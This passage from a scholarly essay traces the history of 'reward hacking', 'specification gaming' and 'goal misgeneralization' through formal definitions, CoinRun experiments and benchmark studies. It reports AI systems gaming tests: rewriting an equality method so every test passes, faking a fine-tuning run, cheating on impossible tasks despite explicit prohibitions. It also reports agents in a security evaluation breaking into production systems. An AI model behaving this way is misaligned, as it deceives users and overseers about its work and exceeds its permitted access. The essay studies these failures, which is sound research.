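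*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises *Concrete Problems* with a full citation and the cleaning robot example, but calls the problem "reward gaming". This is the reverse of a hidden citation, which uses the name without citing the paper.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) comes closer to relabeling. It describes the problems of evolutionary computation under the five headings of *Concrete Problems*. The field had known for decades that evolved solutions exploit their scoring functions, so "reward hacking" was a new label for a familiar problem. But the list also raised the question of whether evolved systems would harm their surroundings, which the field had rarely needed to ask. The paper argues that side effects are often impossible in current experiments by design, but that researchers will no longer be able to avoid the problem if evolved agents move into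 open environments. On side effects, the borrowed list seems to have changed what the paper discusses.

### "Specification gaming" and its list

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, published a list of cases of "specification gaming", in which AI systems had exploited their objectives. DeepMind (2020) explained the idea in a post on 21 April that has become the usual reference. One example is an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and learned to flip the red block over instead.

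The post uses "specification" broadly, so that in reinforcement learning it includes reward design, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. On this reading, reward hacking is one part of specification gaming. The broader term also fits evolved circuits, which have a scoring function but no reward signal in the reinforcement learning sense.

The list was designed to relabel cases that had already been reported, usually in different words, and adding a case to it changed nothing about the original research. The list may still have influenced later work by letting people see that the cases are similar. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites it as evidence that this kind of failure recurs across reinforcement learning systems and is not limited to one domain. That would be hard to conclude from any single entry and laborious to show without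 a list.

Its influence on *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from August 2026, is harder to separate from that of other sources. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them previously undocumented, representing the work of over 100 researchers. They cite both Krakovna's list and *Concrete Problems*, but Krakovna co-wrote the paper, so part of the influence is a coiner continuing her own project. They describe the paper, which Lehman also co-wrote, as a sequel to the 2020 collection on digital evolution. That line of work began with anecdotes that evolutionary researchers told one another, and would probably have continued without either term.

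### A formal definition

For six years "reward hacking" had only informal definitions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) the total under R₂. In most applications R₁ is the true reward, meaning what the designer wants, and R₂ is the proxy used in its place. The pair is **hackable**, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

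J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two reward functions rank the two policies in opposite orders. If this does not happen for any two policies in the set, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally. One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another rewards only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy without the kitchen | Proxy for the attic only |
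|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would rank them the other way. The proxy without the kitchen sometimes ranks two plans equally when one is better, but it never ranks the worse one higher, so it is unhackable.

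That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning just the attic half the time has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. The worse plan scores higher on the proxy, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for doing so and summed. Each policy can therefore be pictured as a point, and each reward function as a direction in which value increases. If two directions differ, some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other. Policies that may act at random fill a region, so there is always room for such a step. Over all such policies, two reward functions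 are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a training signal. They also prove that any finite set of policies allows unhackable pairs outside these two cases.

Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for something a system might do. Skalse and colleagues instead define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, which can hold even if nobody ever trains a system on either of them. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and say that future work should look for cases in which a hackable proxy is still safe.

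*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, revises this definition, calling it too restrictive because practically every proxy fails it. Under the paper's own definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the system's policy before further training. This excludes cases such as rewarding a system for the exact opposite of what one wants. Hacking then occurs if the policy that is best according to the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. Suppose a robot's old routine, the reference policy, was worth 2 to its owner. If optimizing the proxy produces a routine worth 1, the proxy was hackable. If the new routine is worth 2.5, it was not, even though the proxy still ranks some other pairs of routines differently than the owner would.

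*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw's definition, compares it with the 2022 definition, and proves that the reward functions its method produces are not hackable in Laidlaw's sense. Without the 2022 paper, the 2024 paper would have had a different starting point, and the 2025 proof would probably have been about another property. These few theory papers are the clearest evidence of influence in the history of either term.

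However, some of that influence predates 2016. Skalse and colleagues present unhackability as a relaxation of an older idea, that two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They cite Ng's papers from 1999 and 2000 for this idea. The mathematics comes from the literature on reward shaping, which did not use the word "hacking".

The paper also has two titles. The conference proceedings version is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, though its abstract still uses "reward hacking". A title search for either phrase would find only one version.

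### Language models that cheat on tests

Most early examples came from games and simulations. Companies then began training language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer and assign the reward. A model that makes the checks pass without solving the problem earns the same reward as one that solves it.

In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported increasingly clear cases of reward hacking on its tasks, in which systems cheated to get impossibly high scores. Anthropic and OpenAI published research on models whose training had rewarded such cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post about how people use the phrase, repeats one of Anthropic's examples, in which a model changed the method that compares two objects so that it always reported them as equal, and every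 test passed.

Researchers then built benchmarks, several of which Gomez (2026) describes in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* ImpossibleBench gives models tasks that cannot be completed honestly, and frontier models exploited them up to 76 percent of the time. EvilGenie makes coding problems easy to cheat on, and some of its problems have faulty checkers that reject valid solutions.

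Gomez took nine of EvilGenie's faulty problems and tested whether models cheat less if they have a tool for reporting the fault. Eight models cheated in 23.6 percent of runs at baseline and in 5.3 percent when they had both the tool and a written policy against cheating. Gomez dropped six other models that rarely cheated, so the baseline is not typical of models in general. The cheating rate was close to zero on problems whose checkers worked.

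Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid opportunities to cheat in 21 text games. Depending on the game, a model might find a file with the solution, a bug in the game's source code or its opponent's instructions. The software records a hack whenever the model uses one of these opportunities. Twelve models cheated in 17.2 percent of trajectories on average, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment with five models, harder puzzles led to more cheating in most cases.

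By 2026 the term also covered security incidents. Gomez describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents met tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for ways around them, and broke into the production systems of a major AI platform. Gomez sees this as the same pattern as a coding agent that edits its tests.

### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that people now use the phrase for two different things. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that scores highly on the reward function but that the developers would have preferred not to reward, as with the boat. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. In one of METR's tests, for instance, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing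 model further) without changing what the script did. After several failures, the model rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise, so that it looked as if training had taken place.

| | Exploiting a training reward | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the system scores well on | The reward function it is training on | A test or judge that it knows about from the task |
| Whose intention it fails | The developer's | The user's |
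| What an observer needs to see | The training process | The behaviour alone |

Reward hacking and specification gaming often coincide. If training rewards a model for passing tests, and it learns to pass them by overwriting them, it is doing both. But a model that learns to flatter people because its reward came from human raters who like flattery is exploiting a reward without gaming any task. A model can also game a task without having exploited a reward in training. Experimenters have produced models that hardcode answers to tests even though every label in their training data was correct, and others that cheat after training on documents about reward hacking. Cheating can also generalize from other training in which the reward had no flaw.

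Repairing the reward function should therefore help with the training problem, but may do little for task gaming that has another cause. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the training problem, since that matches the older definitions, and calling the other "task gaming."

There is a reasonable case for the wider usage. If a model cheats in a researcher's test environment, the researcher can't say under the strict definition whether it has hacked a reward without knowing whether anybody used the score for training. It seems strange for the right description of an observed act to depend on that. Many authors would rather name the act itself, which is reasonable in research on how to detect or prevent it in deployed systems.

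"Specification gaming" has the same difficulty, since a model can break its specification as well as exploit it. Roth and colleagues tried prompts that explicitly forbade hacking, and models still hacked sometimes. Those models won under the game's scoring but violated their instructions. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whether the specification is the score or the prompt, and most papers don't specify which.

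### Papers that disagree about the terms

The Alignment Forum's *Reward hacking* page describes reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming" and restricts both terms to AI trained with reinforcement learning. That definition excludes the evolved radio, even though Amodei and colleagues had used it to introduce reward hacking.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) use "specification gaming" in two senses within one page. They write that reward hacking is "also known as specification gaming", then list specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking, along with reward tampering, proxy optimization, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. Wireheading, which Amodei and colleagues had generalized into reward hacking, has become one of its subtypes. The team built a separate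 detector for each category and ran them on 15,247 training episodes. Their rate of specification gaming therefore covers only one category of reward hacking, and shouldn't be combined with rates from papers that use the two terms as synonyms.

Parris treats the terms as related but distinct, and attributes specification gaming to Krakovna and reward hacking to Amodei. Gomez uses both in one paper, defining reward hacking as a list of acts (hardcoding an answer or modifying the test files) and "defect-driven specification gaming" as the pattern of doing such things because a fault blocks honest completion. Under Gomez's rule, an agent that edits a test file is reward hacking even if its solution is correct. Neither the 2016 nor the 2022 definition would clearly include that case, because the user got what they wanted.

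Rates from different papers shouldn't be averaged, then. Ulurmak and Kurban give the same warning in their survey, because the label covers distinct mechanisms.

### The missing counts

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of either term on its own, or a propagation score, topic model or lead-lag analysis of the two. There also seems to be no published comparison of dated citation totals for their founding papers.

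The closest work to a history of the two terms' use is *AI safety*, a bibliometric study by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020). They built a search for each of eleven areas in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and adjusted the queries until about 90 percent of a sample of the results was relevant. They then ran the queries in two other databases. Their query for the area that covers reward hacking combines that term with "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming", but omits "specification gaming". They found few papers on the area and called it "emerging". They show the yearly numbers only as a line on a chart, and the data stop in 2019, before DeepMind's post on specification gaming, the formal definition of reward hacking and the work on language models.

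Pooling was sensible for measuring interest in a problem, but the pooled data cannot be used to compare names. The earlier test for relabeling compares old and new names, so it would need a separate count for each. For papers from after about 2024, someone would also have to read them to separate those about training rewards from those about task gaming.

Citation totals for *Concrete Problems* are also an unreliable measure of its influence on the term "reward hacking", because a citation may concern any of the paper's five topics. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, for example, cites it for side effects and cites a different source for reward gaming, so it would add to the total without being evidence of that influence.

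Any count of mentions would also have to allow for the growth of AI safety research. Juric and colleagues found that the field grew significantly from 2015, the year before *Concrete Problems* came out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, dates the growth from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning. Silva found that work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 percent of safety research between 2020 and 2025. By Silva's totals, that is a rise from about 6 papers to about 770. The starting figure is too small to be reliable, but if a fixed fraction of these papers mentioned reward hacking, the number of mentions would have risen more than a hundredfold without the term becoming more popular. Silva links the growth in alignment training and related work to the arrival of chat models.

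### Influence, relabeling and a common cause

The evidence for influence is strongest where one paper uses a specific part of another. Laidlaw and colleagues needed an existing definition to improve on, and Gomez took test problems from EvilGenie. Someone could have written a different definition or built a different benchmark, but these papers would then have differed in identifiable ways.

The evidence that the 2016 paper increased the amount of research is weaker. Amodei and colleagues had asked for experiments and listed ten possible defences. The term became widely known, but six years later Skalse and colleagues knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that focused specifically on reward hacking, a 2022 empirical study by Alexander Pan and colleagues that found it in 5 of 9 settings. Some related work had appeared under other names, such as reward corruption, and the gridworlds had given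 researchers test environments.

A common cause explains much of the rush of work in 2025 and 2026. Any laboratory that trains a model on tests will eventually see it pass them dishonestly, and will have to deal with this because the scores become meaningless. METR found the behaviour while trying to measure abilities, and would have found it whatever the literature called it. The UK's AI Security Institute found what Gomez describes as "cheating" in every model it tested for cyber capabilities. The use of that everyday word suggests that people could recognise the behaviour without the technical term.

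Common cause explains the vocabulary less convincingly. "Cheating", "test tampering" or the older "bugs" would also have worked, so the fact that so many groups chose "reward hacking" suggests that they took the phrase from the alignment literature. Some of this use isn't adoption, though. Amodei runs Anthropic and Olah works there, so when Anthropic writes about reward hacking, two of the people who introduced the term are part of the organisation using it. They may have influenced its research a good deal through hiring and setting priorities, but counting citations would attribute that influence to the paper.

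Reference lists could show whether the name made older work easier to find, as with mechanistic interpretability. Papers on language models gaming their tests could cite the 1999 results on shaping, or the evolutionary researchers' experience with faulty scoring functions, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do. The references do show that a citation can stay attached to the name after its meaning has changed. Gomez cites Skalse and colleagues for the claim that coding agents can pass tests without solving the underlying problem. The cited paper is about pairs of reward functions, and Gomez then uses a different definition. A citation database records this reference the same way as Laidlaw's.

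## Goal misgeneralization: a history of the term

Researchers discussed goal misgeneralization under other names for several years before they settled on this one. Its history is easier to follow than that of reward hacking because much of it centres on one experiment from 2021. The researchers who ran it later renamed the behaviour it showed, but the experiment's design and results stayed the same.

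### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

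The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in training, going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. They counted failures of ability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it reached the end without the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomness reduced it further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than the researchers calculated an agent that could not see it would, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

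Similar things happened in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

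### What counts as a goal

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both the goal of going right and the goal of reaching the wall at the end. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times. The critic, the part of the same agent that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible.

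One can describe any behaviour as pursuing a goal, so it is too easy to attribute goals to systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, whose objective could be to behave like a bottle cap.

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use deals with this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. One explanation treats the system as an agent that acts to earn some reward, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory averaged over possible reward functions. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule for responding to what it observes, and p_dev(τ) is the average over possible rules. A system's goal has misgeneralized if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and on average

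p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tried this out on a 20-by-20 grid. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
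| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these four behaviours correctly, but the researchers wrote the rules that generated them. They acknowledge that in a larger environment it is hard to choose sensible probabilities for the possible goals, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical. The claim about CoinRun therefore depends on watching the agent and on tests like the passable wall.

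### Names before 2022

The worry was familiar in alignment circles by 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons". People often explained it by analogy with evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced humans who care about food and love instead. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues used "reward-result gap" for the difference between what a model was optimized for and what it appears to optimize.

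Hubinger and colleagues thought the term "optimization daemons" potentially misleading and wanted to replace it. They called a trained model a "mesa-optimizer" if it is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the model. They called the problem of matching this internal objective to the training objective "inner alignment". A model is "pseudo-aligned" if the two objectives agree on the training data but not everywhere else.

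Their example was an agent rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the door or to the red objects. They wrote that in the second case "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", which contains most of the later definition of goal misgeneralization.

The 2021 experiments drew heavily on this earlier discussion, and the influence is unusually well documented. Langosco and colleagues built the cheese maze to implement an idea from a 2020 forum post by Evan Hubinger, whom they also thank for guidance, and took the game of keys and chests from a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett. Someone who traced only the phrase "goal misgeneralization" could miss this influence.

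"Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used "objective robustness" as its main term, rather than Hubinger's "inner alignment", because many readers associated "inner alignment" with mesa-optimization, and nobody had shown that the CoinRun agent searches through plans. Hubinger had also used "objective robustness" in 2020, but members of the paper's team said at the time that they were not completely satisfied with it.

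### A new title for the same experiment

The paper first appeared in May 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and a conference listing still uses that title. There, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey describe an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong objective", where "out-of-distribution" means in conditions unlike those of training. The abstract of the June 2022 version repeats this clause but replaces "objective" with "goal". In a footnote, the team explains that it took the term "goal misgeneralization" from a forthcoming paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, and that an earlier version had used "objective robustness failure".

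The CoinRun experiment is a clear case of relabeling because the group had already run it before adopting the new term. Usually, one has to guess what a group would have done without the term.

The rest of the paper also changed between the two versions. David Krueger joined after the first version and proposed the definition based on agents and devices. He also proposed a test of how far the cheese could move in training before the agent stopped relying on its location. The team also replaced the objects in the colour-and-shape test. Nothing suggests that the new name prompted any of these changes.

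The new title can mislead automated searches for the term's first use. arXiv lists a paper under the date of its first version but displays its latest title, so a search of current titles would find "goal misgeneralization" in May 2021, about a year before the team adopted it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, supplied the term but went online on 4 October 2022, so it would appear to use an existing term. Searching the first version of each paper avoids this mistake.

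Langosco's group adopted the name from Shah's group, and Shah had also advised Langosco's team. *Goal Misgeneralization*, the paper by Shah's group, cites the CoinRun result from Langosco's group as earlier work. A citation database can record that the two papers cite each other, but not what each group took from the other.

### A definition for more than games

Langosco and colleagues defined the term for reinforcement learning. Shah's group extended it to learning systems in general, and looked for examples that met three conditions:

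- the system behaves well in training, but does something undesired when conditions change;
- it visibly keeps some of its abilities in the new conditions;
- one can attribute a goal to it, meaning some non-trivial task that it performs almost perfectly there.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) presented goal misgeneralization to a general audience. In one of the group's experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers later paired it with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed anyway and collected penalties.

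Another example used Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Its prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown quantities and then evaluated an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, the model still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The goal attributed to it is to ask at least one question and then answer. This meets the conditions for goal misgeneralization, but so would almost any habit a model picks up from its prompt. Saying that the model copied the pattern of the examples explains the behaviour just as well.

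### Neighbouring terms

Machine learning already had several terms for failures of this kind. The broadest is distribution shift, which researchers use so widely that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology left a variant of the term off its list of safety keywords. Distribution shift refers to a change in circumstances, whatever the system does in response. If the coin has been moved, the distribution has shifted whether the agent falls into a pit, finds the coin or runs past it.

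"Causal confusion" comes from research on imitation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied programs that learn by copying an expert's actions. The training does not show the program which of its observations caused the expert to act. If a dashboard light comes on whenever a human driver brakes, for example, the program may learn to brake when it sees the light, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian. Giving the program more information can therefore make it worse. De Haan and colleagues proposed letting the program find the real causes by interacting with the environment or asking the expert.

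Similarly, in CoinRun the end of the level accompanied the reward without causing it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods for learning the true cause of a reward might reduce goal misgeneralization. Their term also requires that the agent stay competent, and the driving program arguably does not.

The boundary is less clear when a system also has to learn its reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes tests of robots that learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In three tasks, causal confusion about the true reward persisted even with many comparisons. If a robot then faithfully pursues the faulty reward, its training signal was wrong, so the failure is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But the people's choices may have been sound, so the classification depends on which stage of training one examines.

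"Shortcut learning" is the closest term to "goal misgeneralization". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on tests resembling the training data and fails on others. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

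Geirhos and colleagues themselves brought older work under one name. They list "dataset bias", "covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect" as existing terms, and compare these failures to unintended learning in animals. Rats in one experiment seemed to tell colours apart, but were smelling the paint. "Shortcut learning" refers to learning an unintended rule, usually on the assumption that the labels were right. The term applies whether or not the system kept other abilities that it could now use for the wrong purpose.

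In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a common cause of such failures "underspecification". Many solutions can fit the training data equally well, so the data alone cannot determine which one the system learns. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" both earned full reward, so which one the agent learned depended on the tendencies of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect these tendencies to favour goals that are simpler or that yield reward more often along the way.

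| Term | What it names | Abilities kept? | A different goal? | Correct training signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A change in conditions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Causal confusion | Reliance on something that only accompanied the cause | Not specified | Not specified | Usually |
| Shortcut learning | An unintended rule that fails on unfamiliar data | Not specified | Unintended rule, not necessarily a goal | Usually |
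| Underspecification | Several solutions that fit the training data equally well | Not specified | Possible | Usually |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The objection about spurious correlation

A sceptic could say that goal misgeneralization is just spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general, in an agent instead of a classifier. The CoinRun agent relied on position, as the star and moon network did, and varying the coin's position is also the obvious remedy for a spurious correlation. Shah's group partly agrees. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the problem as a strict subset of generalization failures, and an appendix reinterprets image classifiers that use spurious correlations as examples of goal misgeneralization.

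Langosco and colleagues argue that previous research had mostly not distinguished between two kinds of failure. An agent that has lost its abilities may cause accidents, while one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. The two failures also need different fixes. The developers of CoinRun's test suite varied its levels so that agents would learn general skills, and they did. But this variety did not teach them the intended goal, which required varying the position of the coin.

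This reply works well for agents but is weak for classifiers. If a network labels cows by the grass around them, it is hard to say which abilities it has kept, other than the one that failed. Langosco and colleagues agree that the two failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a system trains on labelled examples. The argument about danger also concerns systems far more capable than these, since the CoinRun agent's failure only makes it miss a coin.

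One can also judge the distinction by the experiments it leads to. Someone interested only in spurious correlation would have had little reason to count deaths separately from missed coins, or to let the agent run through the wall, so in that sense the idea changed the work. But the team was already making the first of these comparisons when it called the problem "objective robustness", so the idea had this effect before the name "goal misgeneralization" came into use.

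The word "misgeneralization" also has critics, who object that it implies the training data had one correct generalization and the system missed it. The data allowed several, and only the designers knew which one they meant.

### Who uses the term, and how

Surveys have adopted the term as a category. The survey of AI alignment that Jiaming Ji and colleagues first posted in 2023 treats goal misgeneralization and reward hacking as two main ways training goes wrong, and it explains goal misgeneralization with the CoinRun agent. The survey spreads the term and the example together, but it classifies other people's work, so it is weak evidence that the term changed anyone's experiments.

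*CoinRun* (2023), subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is better evidence. It trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and steps as Langosco and colleagues had used, then tried an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards there. The standard agent did 3.63 percent better than the point of comparison, but the paper suggests this might only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. The paper was therefore testing whether a system has the right goal or has only retained its abilities, and without the 2021 experiment it would have needed a different benchmark.

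A count based only on the spelling "misgeneralization" would miss the 2023 paper and DeepMind's post, which both use "misgeneralisation".

Other papers, such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), mention the term without testing anything. Some researchers study very similar failures under an older name, causal confusion. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), robots learned a task from demonstrations in which six irrelevant cubes always had the same colours and positions. When the researchers changed the scene, a modified method succeeded in 82 to 96 percent of trials, depending on the change. But a success rate does not show whether a robot that failed was reaching skilfully for the wrong place or had stopped working properly, so it cannot establish whether this was goal misgeneralization.

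Language models are harder to classify because outsiders rarely know what signal trained them. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by the reward the system earns. A system that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on it. Applying this test requires the original reward function, which companies seldom publish. The models that hardcoded test answers despite correct training labels may be cases of goal misgeneralization. They kept their coding ability, but it would take an experiment like the passable wall to show whether they had also acquired a different goal or only a bad habit.

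Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of "goal misgeneralization", a propagation score for it, or a coded sample of the papers that use it. So the share of papers that test the three added conditions (retained ability, a different goal and a correct training signal) is unknown, for 2025 and 2026 as for earlier years. A coder could record, for each paper:

1. whether the authors measured ability separately from success at the intended task;
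2. whether they tested the supposed goal against at least one rival, as the passable wall did;
3. whether they had access to the training signal and checked that it was correct.

Papers that meet none of the three conditions would mostly be surveys and introductions. The sample should also include papers that use "causal confusion" or "shortcut", since the 2025 work on robots might meet all three, and a search for "goal misgeneralization" would miss it.
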